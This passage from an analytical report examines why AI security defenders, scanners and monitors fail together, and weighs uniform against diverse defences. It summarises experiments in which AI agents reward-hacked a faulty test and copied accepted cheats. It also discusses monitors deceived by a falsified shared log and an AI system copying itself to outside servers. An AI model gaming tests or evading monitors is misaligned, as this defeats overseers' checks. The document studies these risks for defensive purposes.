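The same reasoning applies to scanners that look for flaws in software. Suppose a fifth of all flaws are hard to spot, and each scanner has a 30% chance of missing a hard flaw and a 5% chance of missing an easy one, so it misses 10% overall. On any particular flaw, the scanners succeed or fail independently. Two scanners then both miss 9% of the hard flaws and 0.25% of the easy ones, which comes to 2% of all flaws, twice the 1% a defender would expect from multiplying 10% by 10%.

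| Scanners | All miss a flaw, if every flaw is equally hard | All miss a flaw, if a fifth are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.55% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.049% |

Each extra scanner still helps, but multiplying the scanners' individual failure rates underestimates how often they all fail together, and by a larger factor as more are added. With five scanners, the true rate is almost 50 times the estimate.

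In general, let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input, and let p be the average of θ over all inputs. Two programs both fail with probability

p² + Var(θ),

where Var(θ) measures how much the difficulty varies from one input to another. Eckhardt and Lee prove that failures are independent only if every input is equally difficult, apart from inputs that never come up. That is hardly ever true of a real task. Their model also explains when voting backfires: if most programmers would get an input wrong, adding more versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

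The formula assumes that all the programs come from the same population and so tend to fail on the same inputs. A tool that works differently may fail on different ones. Suppose a second kind of scanner also misses 10% of flaws, but misses only 5% of those that are hard for the first kind and 11.25% of the rest. One scanner of each kind would both miss just 0.75% of flaws, compared with 1% if they failed independently. The gain from a second tool therefore depends on whether it misses different flaws, which choosing a different brand doesn't guarantee.

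### The risk floor

Defenders can also combine models by averaging their judgements, for example on how suspicious a file looks. Suppose each of N models makes errors with variance σ², a measure of how widely the errors spread, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they always move together. The variance of the average error is

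(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first part shrinks as the defender adds models. The second part, ρσ², is the risk floor, the portion of the group's error that stays the same whatever N is. The table sets σ² to 1.

| Number of models | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

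If the correlation is 0.5, even an unlimited number of models does no better than two independent ones. This comparison can also understate the problem, because variance leaves out any error that all the models make every time.

A defender who reacts when any one model raises an alarm cares more about the chance that all of them stay silent. If two models each miss a share p of attacks, both miss

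p² + ρp(1 − p).

In the scanner example, the correlation is only 0.11, yet it doubles the joint misses. The effect is larger when failures are rarer. If each model misses 1% of attacks, a correlation of 0.1 makes joint misses 11 times as common as they would be if the models failed independently.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) estimates the floor for AI models that trade in a financial market. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 scenarios, each with a different gap between an asset's price and its true value, along with different price trends and analysts' opinions. A good trader buys when the price is below the true value and sells when it is above, so Ross and colleagues removed the part of each model's trading that the gap explained. They then measured how closely the rest of the trading moved together in each of the 21 possible pairs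 of models.

The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and the floor was 0.010, which implies a correlation between models of roughly one half. Averaging seven such models would lower the variance to about 0.012, whereas averaging seven independent models would lower it to 0.003. The correlation was higher for more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

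The remainder can include sensible reactions to a trend or an analyst's opinion as well as error. The floor therefore measures the behaviour the models share, only some of which would be harmful.

Acting alike can even be useful. In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which AI models traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. When the models had accurate information about the asset, its price followed its true value more closely as their share of the market grew.

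The researchers then added eight pieces of commentary to every round, all claiming that the information overstated the asset's value by 25–30% and telling the models to trade on a lower figure. When every trader was an AI model, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. One of the three models moved the price in the right direction with only 42% of its trades, which is worse than chance, whereas all three had done so with every trade when the commentary was neutral.

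For AI defenders, the nearest equivalent of the false commentary is a false entry in a threat list that many products use. Each simulated market contained only one kind of AI model, so the experiment did not test whether a mixture would have resisted the commentary better. Ross and colleagues' theory predicts that mixing models would do little against misinformation that reaches all of them. They describe their market as simplified and leave open whether the results apply in other fields.

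### How much a different developer helps

Studies of right and wrong answers cover many more models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350. On multiple-choice questions from HELM, a leaderboard run at Stanford, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. On questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, most of which had more options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

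Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors on the two sets of questions. On a third task, rating job applicants, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

They also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although they knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. A defender who bought one model from each company would have gained almost nothing on those questions.

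Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied a case closer to monitoring, in which two models judge whether a claim is true and nobody investigates if both accept it. They tested 15 open models from five families, using two kinds of simple classifier to read the models' judgements from their internal activity. With the first kind, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within a family (9.8%). With the second kind, that share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within a family (8.4%).

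The formula for joint misses explains why a clear drop in correlation had so little effect. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers joint acceptance from 9.8% to 8.2%. Cutting each model's error rate to 15% instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, lowers it to 6.8%. A defender who picks a less accurate model for variety can therefore easily end up with higher joint acceptance of false claims. In this study, the pairs from different families did include some weaker models, which offset part of the benefit.

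The results on common developers look contradictory when set side by side:

| Study | Number of models | Effect of a common developer or family |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, trading | 7 | No significant effect |
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face questions | 349 | Same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often |
| Kim and colleagues, HELM questions | 71 | Same wrong answer 2.2 points more often |
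| Kim and colleagues, job applicants | 20 | No significant effect |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true or false claims | 15 | Higher correlation, but almost the same rate of joint error |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the difference in the studies' sizes. Ross and colleagues list eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them contain only three pairs from the same company. A study that small could easily miss a modest effect. Kim and colleagues compared 349 models on the Hugging Face questions, which gives about 60,000 pairs, enough to detect a small effect.

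Using models from different developers probably makes their failures more independent, but not by much. On the HELM questions, moving to another company removes less than a tenth of the agreement beyond chance. Differences between individual pairs matter far more. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% for some pairs to 29% for others, so a defender would do better to test particular pairs than to rely on the models having different developers.

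The same limit applies to adding models to a panel. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study in which nine leading AI judges together provided only about as much information as two independent ones would. By the risk-floor formula, a correlation of about 0.44 between the judges would be enough to produce this result.

### Whether better models are more alike

Kim and colleagues agree with Ross and colleagues that more capable models have more in common, even when they come from different companies. So do Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so accurate models can look similar even when they fail independently. Goel and colleagues corrected for this and still found that models' mistakes became more alike as capability rose.

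When models wrote programs, however, Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models, although several programs by the same strong model still tended to fail together. Most of the models in that study were small or fairly old, and writing a program differs from choosing among listed answers, so both findings may be right. The trend is well supported for multiple-choice questions, but it may not hold for every kind of security work.

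Models whose failures are more correlated can still fail together less often if each one misses fewer attacks. If two models each miss 20% of attacks and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, 8.8% of attacks get past both. If two better models each miss 5%, with a correlation of 0.6, 3.1% get past both. The defender is safer with the better pair, but the second model in that pair catches a smaller share of the attacks that the first one misses.

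Similarity causes a further problem when one AI model checks another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of others, and all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. A monitor may likewise be too lenient towards an AI system that makes mistakes the monitor would also make.

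### Inherited weaknesses

Models from different companies resemble each other partly because developers often train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model may then inherit the stronger model's weaknesses.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measured how independently models fail by counting the different attacks needed to defeat a given share of a group. The score is 0.1 if one attack defeats all ten models in a group, and 1 if each model needs its own attack. Groups of language models that had learned from a common teacher scored lower than the models they started from.

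In a simpler experiment with programs that recognise handwritten digits, training on a common teacher lowered the group's score, while each program remained about as hard to attack on its own. Testing one model at a time would not have revealed the change. The study assumes an attacker who can examine the models' inner workings, so it probably overstates the danger for models that companies keep private. It still suggests that a defender should ask what a model learned from as well as who sells it.

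### Imitation

Models can also start to fail together after training, by copying one another. This imitation is a form of contagion, unlike inherited weaknesses, which are a common exposure.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. They could respond honestly, by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

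In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. When agents could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated too. When they saw only honest work, 4% cheated. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw the rejected work still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

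This resembles the manager who invests because a colleague did, although the agents had no careers to protect. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat works as a kind of permission and also gives the other agents a method to use. AI monitors that read each other's verdicts might converge on a mistake in the same way, even if each would have judged correctly alone.

Imitation was far from universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. A mixed team might include some members that don't spread cheating, but this was not tested in the large networks, which all ran on a single model. Early warnings also worked well. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but this fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a warning and to 2 after a second warning. Once the system had accepted a cheat, however, 82% of agents copied it despite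 a warning.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The cheating also faded in some conditions, and none of the 3,055 agents in the large networks cheated on their second problem. The results show that imitation can make agents fail together, but not how often this happens in real organisations.

### What security tools miss in common

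Answering multiple-choice questions and making simulated trades are very different from defending a hospital. A few studies have compared AI tools on real security tasks, and their results vary.

In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), AI reviewers looked for flaws in 265 pieces of software. Every reviewer that examined the code directly missed the flaws in 23 of them, or about 9%. These may be the hard inputs of Eckhardt and Lee's theory. But a more elaborate procedure, which used a model from Anthropic, found six of the 22 it managed to examine. The procedure found 31 flaws that the Opus model missed when reviewing code directly, and missed 11 that Opus found that way. How a defender uses a model can therefore change which flaws it catches. The procedure also reported many more possible problems, which gave it more chances to be right and would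 give staff more reports to check.

Combining different methods looks more promising than combining similar models. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026) compared AI reviewers with Snyk Code, a scanner that follows fixed rules. On a set of 108 flaws, Snyk Code found 89 and the best AI reviewer in the main comparison found 85, but they tended to find different kinds. Together they found as many as all the tested tools combined, though that total leaves out any flaws that every tool missed. Snyk sells the scanner and its name is on the benchmark, so the result needs independent confirmation.

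*QuiLL* (2025) found that several AI models detected largely the same flaws, and that some flaws went undetected by every model. Studies of repair disagree about how much models overlap. In *PATCHEVAL* (2025), at least one of 13 approaches could repair 98 flaws, but all 13 could repair only five of these, and 15 were repairable by just one approach. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested 14 models on 56 flaws and found only two that just one model could repair, so combining the models would have added little. The results may differ partly because *PATCHEVAL* included agents that can work through a repair in several steps. Low overlap is also weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because one poor tool can shrink the list of flaws that every tool can repair.

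People who maintain widely used software report that different AI tools find the same flaws. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, wrote in April that separate groups using language models were reporting the same flaws before the developers had announced a fix. The Linux developer greg k-h (2026) replied that his project was receiving duplicates within days. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) estimated that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, had been reported more than once, while the false reports were "all invalid in their own ways".

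These duplicates include only flaws that the tools find, so they are a poor guide to the flaws that the tools all miss. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Two groups each have an even chance of finding any of 80 easy flaws, and neither can find the other 20. Each group finds about 40, and about 20 of those appear on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's flaws, and assuming that it also found half of all the flaws gives an estimated total of 80. That estimate leaves out the 20 hard flaws, which an attacker with a different method might find first.

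No published study appears to have measured how often defenders' tools miss the same flaws in real use. Researchers would need a set of flaws discovered by other means, such as through attacks that used them, and records of which tools had already examined the same code without reporting them.

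## When uniform defence is safer and when it is not

The danger of defenders missing the same attacks depends on how many of them must fail to cause serious harm. The banking models mostly assume that failures do more damage when they happen together. That assumption fits some of the harms AI defenders try to prevent. For others, a single breach does all the damage, so the defenders may be safer if they are alike.

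### How many failures it takes

The two-bank figures with an ε of 10% can also describe two defenders. If the defenders use different defences, each fails 10% of the time, independently of the other. They fail together 2% of the time if both use the same, better mixture of defences.

| Failures needed for the harm | Different defences | Same better mixture |
|---|---|---|
| One | 19% | 2% |
| Both | 1% | 2% |

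Sharing the mixture cuts the risk by about nine tenths if one failure is enough, but doubles it if the harm requires both.

When one failure is enough to cause the harm, part of the gain from a shared defence comes from uniformity itself. If the shared defence fails 10% of the time, as each separate one does, the chance of a breach somewhere still drops from 19% to 10%, because the two failures now coincide. Even a worse shared defence would lower that chance, as long as it failed less than 19% of the time. However, the chance of both defenders failing rises from 1% to 10%, or more if the shared defence is worse.

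In larger groups, many harms lie between these extremes. With ten defenders and the same failure rates, the figures are these:

| Failures needed for the harm | Different defences | Same better mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 2% |
| 2 | 26% | 2% |
| 3 | 7% | 2% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 2% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 2% |

Uniform defence is safer when three or fewer failures are enough to cause the harm, and more dangerous when it takes four or more. This threshold is higher when the separate defences are poor. If each fails 30% of the time, uniform defence is safer for harms that take up to six failures.

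Some harms add up, so ten breaches do ten times the damage of one. The expected damage then depends only on how often each defender fails, and the shared mixture is better because its failure rate is 2% rather than 10%.

### Weakest link and best shot

Economists make a similar distinction for public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contributed. Economists usually assume that the amount available is the sum of what people contribute. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest contribution counts, and under the best-shot rule, only the largest one counts.

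Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies these rules to computer security and illustrates them with the defence of a city. If the city has one wall, attackers can climb over its lowest point, so security depends on the weakest link. The same is true of any harm that takes only one breach. If the city has several walls, one behind another, security depends only on the highest. This is the best-shot case, which applies to any harm that requires every defender to fail.

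Varian asked how much effort each defender would make. Suppose four defenders each gain 100 if the system holds, a unit of effort costs them 1, 2, 5 and 10 respectively, and the chance of failure is e^−x, where x is the effort that counts. A defender acting alone stops adding effort when the chance of failure has fallen to its cost per unit of effort divided by 100.

| | Chance of failure if each decides alone | Chance of failure that is best for the group |
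|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 10% | 4.5% |
| Best shot | 1% | 0.25% |

In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by doing more than the defender with a cost of 10, so everyone matches that defender's effort. In the best-shot case, the defender with the lowest cost does all the work. Adding a fifth defender with a cost of 20 doubles the chance of failure to 20% in the weakest-link case but leaves it at 1% in the best-shot case. Varian found more generally that adding defenders with varying costs makes weakest-link systems less reliable.

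This strengthens the case for good shared tools where one breach is enough to cause failure. There, a tool that cut the fourth defender's cost from 10 to 5 would halve the chance of failure for everyone, though it would change nothing in the best-shot case.

Another problem with best-shot harms is that each defender can leave the work to someone else. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, found that people contributed most reliably under the weakest-link rule and shirked most under the best-shot rule, as theory predicts. An organisation that knows several others are watching for the same threat may therefore watch less carefully.

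These models explain how much effort defenders make but leave out the weaknesses they share. Four defenders who all try hard but use the same tool can still fail together, so it matters both how many must fail for the whole defence to fail and how likely they are to fail at the same time.

### Sorting the harms

| Harm | Failures needed | Effect of sharing one good defence |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a dangerous AI model that several laboratories hold | One | Makes the harm less likely |
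| A misbehaving AI system copying itself to an outside server | One | Makes the harm less likely, if nearly all server owners take part |
| Fraud against separate companies | Losses add up | Helps if each company becomes safer |
| Loss of hospital care across a region | Several | Depends on spare capacity |
| A warning missed by several monitors, any of which could raise the alarm | All | Makes the harm more likely, unless the shared monitor is very good |

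If three laboratories have equally dangerous models, a thief needs to steal only one, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Using different security at the other two does little to limit the harm. The laboratories should all adopt the best security available, even if that makes their defences identical.

The same reasoning applies to a misbehaving AI system looking for a server to run on, but the number of defenders is a serious obstacle to uniform defence. If 1,000 servers each have an independent 1% chance of letting it in, at least one almost certainly will. A shared defence that fails 1% of the time would reduce the risk to 1%, but only if every owner installed it. One owner who doesn't install it and has a 10% chance of failure keeps the risk at 10% or more.

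Hospitals can take each other's patients, so a region may cope with a few closures. If a region with ten hospitals can manage without two of them, harm begins with the third closure. In the table for ten defenders, the chance of harm is then 2% with uniform defence and 7% with different defences. If the region can manage without three, different defences are slightly safer, at 1.3% against 2%. Spare capacity thus makes diversity more valuable, because a region that can absorb scattered failures is at risk mainly from joint ones.

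The protection that a group of monitors gives depends on how many alarms it takes to stop the AI system. If one alarm is enough, a dangerous act gets through only when every monitor misses it. If most monitors must agree, the act gets through when about half of them miss it. But the one-alarm rule is more prone to halting useful work, because a single mistaken monitor can stop the system.

Uniformity can be safer at one level of a defence and less safe at another. Suppose a thief needs to succeed at only one of two laboratories. Each laboratory uses two monitors, every monitor misses 10% of thefts, and different monitors miss them independently.

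| Arrangement | At least one laboratory misses the theft |
|---|---|
| Each laboratory runs two copies of its own monitor | 19% |
| Each laboratory has two different monitors, four in all | 2% |
| Both laboratories have the same two different monitors | 1% |

The best arrangement is for every laboratory to use the same mix of different monitors. Real monitors rarely fail this independently, and overlap in their failures would raise every figure except the first. The ranking stays the same as long as the two monitors' mistakes overlap only partly.

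One attack can also cause several kinds of harm. When criminals break into a group of hospitals, the damage from stolen records grows roughly in proportion to the number of hospitals, while the damage from closed wards grows faster than that. A shared security product could therefore reduce the damage from stolen records but increase the damage from closed wards.

### An attacker who looks for the shared weakness

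These figures are based on the assumption that failures are random, but attackers choose where to strike and can reuse a method that works. Cowan (2003) warned in *Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness* that variety protects against random faults much better than against an intelligent opponent. An attacker needs only about twice the effort to defeat two different systems, and the defender also pays about twice as much to run both.

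Being able to reuse a method can make an attack worth attempting. In Varian's model of one attacker and one defender, the attacker gives up if the defender has the lower ratio of cost to benefit. Suppose effort costs the defender 2 for a benefit of 100, a ratio of 2%, and costs the attacker 3 for a benefit of 50, a ratio of 6%, so the attacker gives up. If the same method would work on ten identical defenders, the attacker's benefit rises to 500 and the ratio falls to 0.6%. The attacker now has the lower ratio, and the defender has to do everything possible just to keep up.

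Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, develop this idea for financial firms whose AI agents all run on one foundation model. Both work at the US Federal Reserve but write in their own names. They treat a faulty update as a common shock with a fixed probability. A deliberate attack is different because its probability depends on what the attacker can gain. Their attacker can strike either the shared model, which harms all K firms, or a single firm. The shared model is the better target when K exceeds

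K* = (c_c + Π_c − c_i + λv) / (λM),

where M is the harm to each firm from an attack on the model, v is the harm from attacking a single firm, and λ is the value the attacker puts on harm. The costs of the two attacks are c_c and c_i, and Π_c is the expected punishment for attacking the model.

Suppose that M and v are both 1, and that attacking the shared model costs 15 while attacking one firm costs 1. A criminal who values harm at 1 and expects a punishment of 20 attacks the model only if more than 35 firms use it. A hostile government that values harm at 10 and fears no punishment attacks it if at least three do.

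Nagaraj and Lee also let the attacker choose how hard to try. The probability of an attack on the model then rises in proportion to the number of firms until it reaches 100%. In one of their examples, it is 0.5% with 10 firms and 5% with 100.

This weakens the case for uniform defence, but not equally for every harm. Suppose a shared defence fails 1% of the time for each defender that uses it, and a separate defence always fails 10% of the time:

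| Defenders | Shared defence fails | At least one separate defence fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 19% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 30 | 30% | 96% |

When ten defenders share a defence, each is no safer than it would be alone, and when 30 share it, each is three times as likely to fail. With 30, sharing is worse if losses add up, but still much better if one breach is enough to cause the harm.

The result depends on the attacker's prize growing with the number of users while the cost of the attack stays the same. But a supplier with more customers has more money to spend on security, which could raise the cost of attacking it. If that cost rose as fast as the prize, the shared model would never become the preferred target. Nobody has measured whether the prize or the cost grows faster.

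An attacker who reuses one method can also undo the benefit of dividing a network. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, an attack from one well-chosen starting point reaches 80% of the agents in an undivided network, but only 5% if the network consists of 16 isolated groups. An attacker who gets into all 16 groups reaches 80% again. If the groups share passwords or a supplier, the attacker may be able to get into all of them the same way.

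### Where defensive AI helps

Defenders can use AI too, and Nagaraj and Lee argue that it matters greatly what they use it for. In their model, the attacker has a fixed amount of effort to divide between a route that defenders can watch and one that they cannot. More spending on detection makes the watched route less rewarding, so the attacker moves to the other. They associate the unwatched route with irreversible acts, such as a payment that nobody can call back. Their formulas and example values give these results, in arbitrary units of harm:

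| Spending on detection | Attacker's effort on the unwatched route | Harm through the watched route | Harm through the unwatched route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 99.8% | less than 0.01 | 0.40 |

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that AI used for detection reduces ordinary losses but increases the worst ones, and that only AI used for prevention reduces the worst losses. Prevention here means removing the ability to do harm, for example by finding and removing unnecessary permissions or setting a hard limit on payments. In their model, prevention also makes the target less attractive, so halving the opportunity for an irreversible act cuts its frequency to a quarter.

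The advice to prefer prevention is sensible, but the example is more favourable to detection than the paper's conclusion suggests. Detection reduces total harm from 1.08 to 0.40, and it makes things worse overall only if a unit of irreversible harm counts for more than about 3.7 units of reversible harm. The example also assumes that the attacker's effort is fixed, whereas a real criminal who finds the easy route closed might give up or attack someone else.

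Nagaraj and Lee also assume that an irreversible act takes no time, so no monitor can interrupt it. This assumption fits a payment better than the theft of an AI model, because copying very large files may take long enough for someone to notice. They accept that monitoring becomes useful when an act takes time, and they count deliberate delays as a form of prevention.

They derive the same risk floor for monitors that share a foundation model as for any group with correlated errors. They add that monitors can also share a blind spot through the information they receive. If five monitors read the same activity log, an attacker who falsifies the log deceives all five. Monitors that count an AI agent's destructive operations without recording what it destroys will not notice when it moves from test copies to the main version of the code. Buying the monitors from five different AI companies would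 not help in either case.

All these results come from a preliminary paper that uses invented values and assumes one rational attacker who knows how the defences work. Nagaraj and Lee call the attacker's abilities the least certain part. The direction of the effects is plausible, but a regulator cannot use the model to decide how many users a supplier may safely have.

### The dispute over software monoculture

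Security specialists argued about uniform systems long before defenders used AI models. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) criticised the dominance of Microsoft Windows, which made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer had spread between computers with little need to adapt, because nearly all the computers had the same flaws.

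Geer and colleagues separated two kinds of national danger. One is to the few systems that are unique and indispensable, such as those that handle emergency calls, which a government can protect by paying for guards and backups. The other is an attack that spreads through millions of ordinary computers. Backups don't help against that if they have the same flaw, so Geer and colleagues wanted different kinds of computer and proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or in government.

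The trade association that published the report had already warned about Microsoft's power during the American antitrust case, but it said the authors had reached their conclusions independently. The argument also drew serious technical objections.

One argument for uniformity was cost. In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), Dave Aucsmith replied to Geer that an airline standardises its fleet because that makes aircraft cheaper to buy, run and maintain. It does not buy as many types as possible in case a design fault grounds one of them. Organisations standardise their computers for the same reason, and many would have to rewrite their own applications for each additional system.

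Sommerfeld (2003), in *Monoculture*, also pointed out that a programmer who has to support more protocols, the rules by which computers communicate, has less time to get each one right. Sommerfeld still considered it dangerous for everyone to run the same program, since most exploitable flaws are mistakes in programs rather than in protocols.

Schneier (2010), who co-wrote the original report, found its analysis incomplete in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*. Computers with the same operating system already differ in their settings, networks and security software. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Schneier also thought experts could protect one system better than less expert staff could protect two, and that a second system adds little variety while giving attackers more ways in.

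An example combines these objections. Suppose an organisation's experts can reduce the yearly chance of a breach to 5% if they look after one system. If they divide their time between two, each system has a 15% chance of a breach, independently of the other.

| | One system | Two systems, half the computers each |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker gets in somewhere | 5% | 28% |
| Every computer fails | 5% | 2.3% |

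Much of the dispute therefore arises because people had different harms in mind. Geer and colleagues worried about millions of computers failing together, and variety helps against that even in this unfavourable example. Schneier's objection that variety gives intruders extra ways in applies to an organisation that wants to keep every intruder out.

The dispute over cost and skill remains. AI agents could reduce the cost of maintaining a second system, but also an attacker's cost of finding a second method. Whether variety is worth paying for depends partly on which effect is larger.

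### What common practice prevents

The best current evidence for uniform defence is that so many victims lack basic security. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC as saying that the attacks involved no new weaknesses and that the attackers' tools gave them no unusual abilities. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, which left less room for error. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026) adds that the agency thought good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

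When defenders are this weak, the gain from common practice can easily outweigh the danger of joint failure. Suppose 100 hospitals each have a 20% chance of suffering a successful attack each year, so about 20 of them do. They then all adopt the same good practice, which cuts the ordinary risk to 1% but adds a 1% chance each year that one unforeseen flaw defeats them all. On average, about two hospitals a year now suffer a successful attack. The old situation would be preferable only if a joint failure of all 100 were more than about 19 times as bad as 100 separate failures.

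The case for uniform practice is much weaker among hospitals that are already well defended. If each had only a 2% chance of a successful attack, uniform practice would leave the average at about two successful attacks a year. It would then be worse if a joint failure did any more harm than 100 separate ones. Uniform practice should therefore do most good among weak defenders, and organisations that have mastered the basics have more reason to differ.

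The NCSC's statement is a judgement about attacks it knew of, not a controlled comparison. Nagaraj and Lee's model suggests caution, because most attackers want money and choose easy victims, so the record of past attacks contains little about the few who would rather disrupt a shared system. Those few could pose a serious danger even if the record is full of preventable attacks.

The threat is also changing. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned in November that organisations had saved money on technology and left old weaknesses for AI to find. On 1 December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that advances in the leading models change the risk for all organisations. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking exercise, which contained no planted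 flaw. The NCSC advised organisations to put fewer systems on the internet and to install patches within hours. Fast patching helps only once a fix exists, but having fewer systems online reduces the risk from undiscovered flaws.

### One flaw and one fix: PHP in October 2026

The two PHP flaws known as PHP2Shell, which AI-assisted audits helped uncover in October 2026, show both the risk and the benefit of uniformity. An attacker could use them to run malicious code on a website's server without logging in, and an estimated 70% of websites run PHP. But one group of developers could also write a repair for all those sites.

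The developers announced that emergency updates would be released on 21 October. Details of the flaws had already leaked, and *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw attempts to use them before the updates appeared. Some people suggested changing settings as a stopgap, but one of PHP's core developers replied that only patching would help (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Everyone who used PHP had to wait for the same fix.

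Malwarebytes' *PHP2Shell* (2026) explains that some site owners took their sites offline until they could install the fix. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access. This was a sensible way for each site to avoid a breach, but it made many sites harder to reach at the same time, even though nobody had attacked most of them.

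Mass patching followed around the world (Kerner, *PHP2Shell explained*, 2026). By 26 October attackers had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but SC Media UK found no reports of widespread success (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, October 2026). That is encouraging, though reports from the first five days could miss intruders who had quietly stolen data or left themselves a way back in.

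Suppose the web is split evenly among ten languages, and each has a flaw this serious once every ten years. A tenth of sites are then vulnerable about once a year, whereas with one language every site is vulnerable once a decade. The average site is in danger equally often in both cases, so variety doesn't reduce the total number of stolen databases unless it also discourages attackers. It does make it very unlikely that most of the web is vulnerable at once. But ten groups of developers have to find and repair the flaws, each with fewer people checking its code.

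PHP users were also less uniform than the figure of 70% suggests, which probably made them less safe. The developers released fixes for four versions, from 8.2 to 8.5, but one report that Tsai quotes said the attack probably worked on versions as old as PHP 5, from 2004. Some owners of older sites may have got a repaired version from their hosting company or operating-system supplier, but the others had the flaw and no fix. Using different versions protects users only if some versions lack the flaw, and these mostly differed in how easy they were to repair.

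A shared fix also protects only against the flaws it covers. On 26 October, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* that a further flaw could let attackers run code on PHP servers and would not get an emergency patch.

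## Measures that would limit joint failure of AI defenders

Bank regulators measure what banks have in common, make them hold capital buffers, put extra duties on the most important banks and run exercises for the whole system. Economists have also proposed rewarding banks for being different. Most of these measures have some equivalent for AI defenders, but an equivalent for capital is hard to find, and it is unclear who would be in charge.

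### Measuring what defenders share

Suppose ten hospitals buy security software from five companies, two hospitals from each. The chance that two hospitals picked at random have the same supplier is 11%. If four of the five companies built their products on the same foundation model, the chance that the two hospitals depend on the same model is 64%. A useful survey therefore has to cover the suppliers' own suppliers, including the providers of their foundation models.

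Published figures rarely show which suppliers and foundation models firms rely on. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports a Bank of England and FCA survey that found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of the systems that matter most to these firms. The figure doesn't show whether that AI comes from two suppliers or fifty. Suppliers could provide much of the missing information, because a foundation-model company knows which businesses pay for its model, and those businesses know their own customers.

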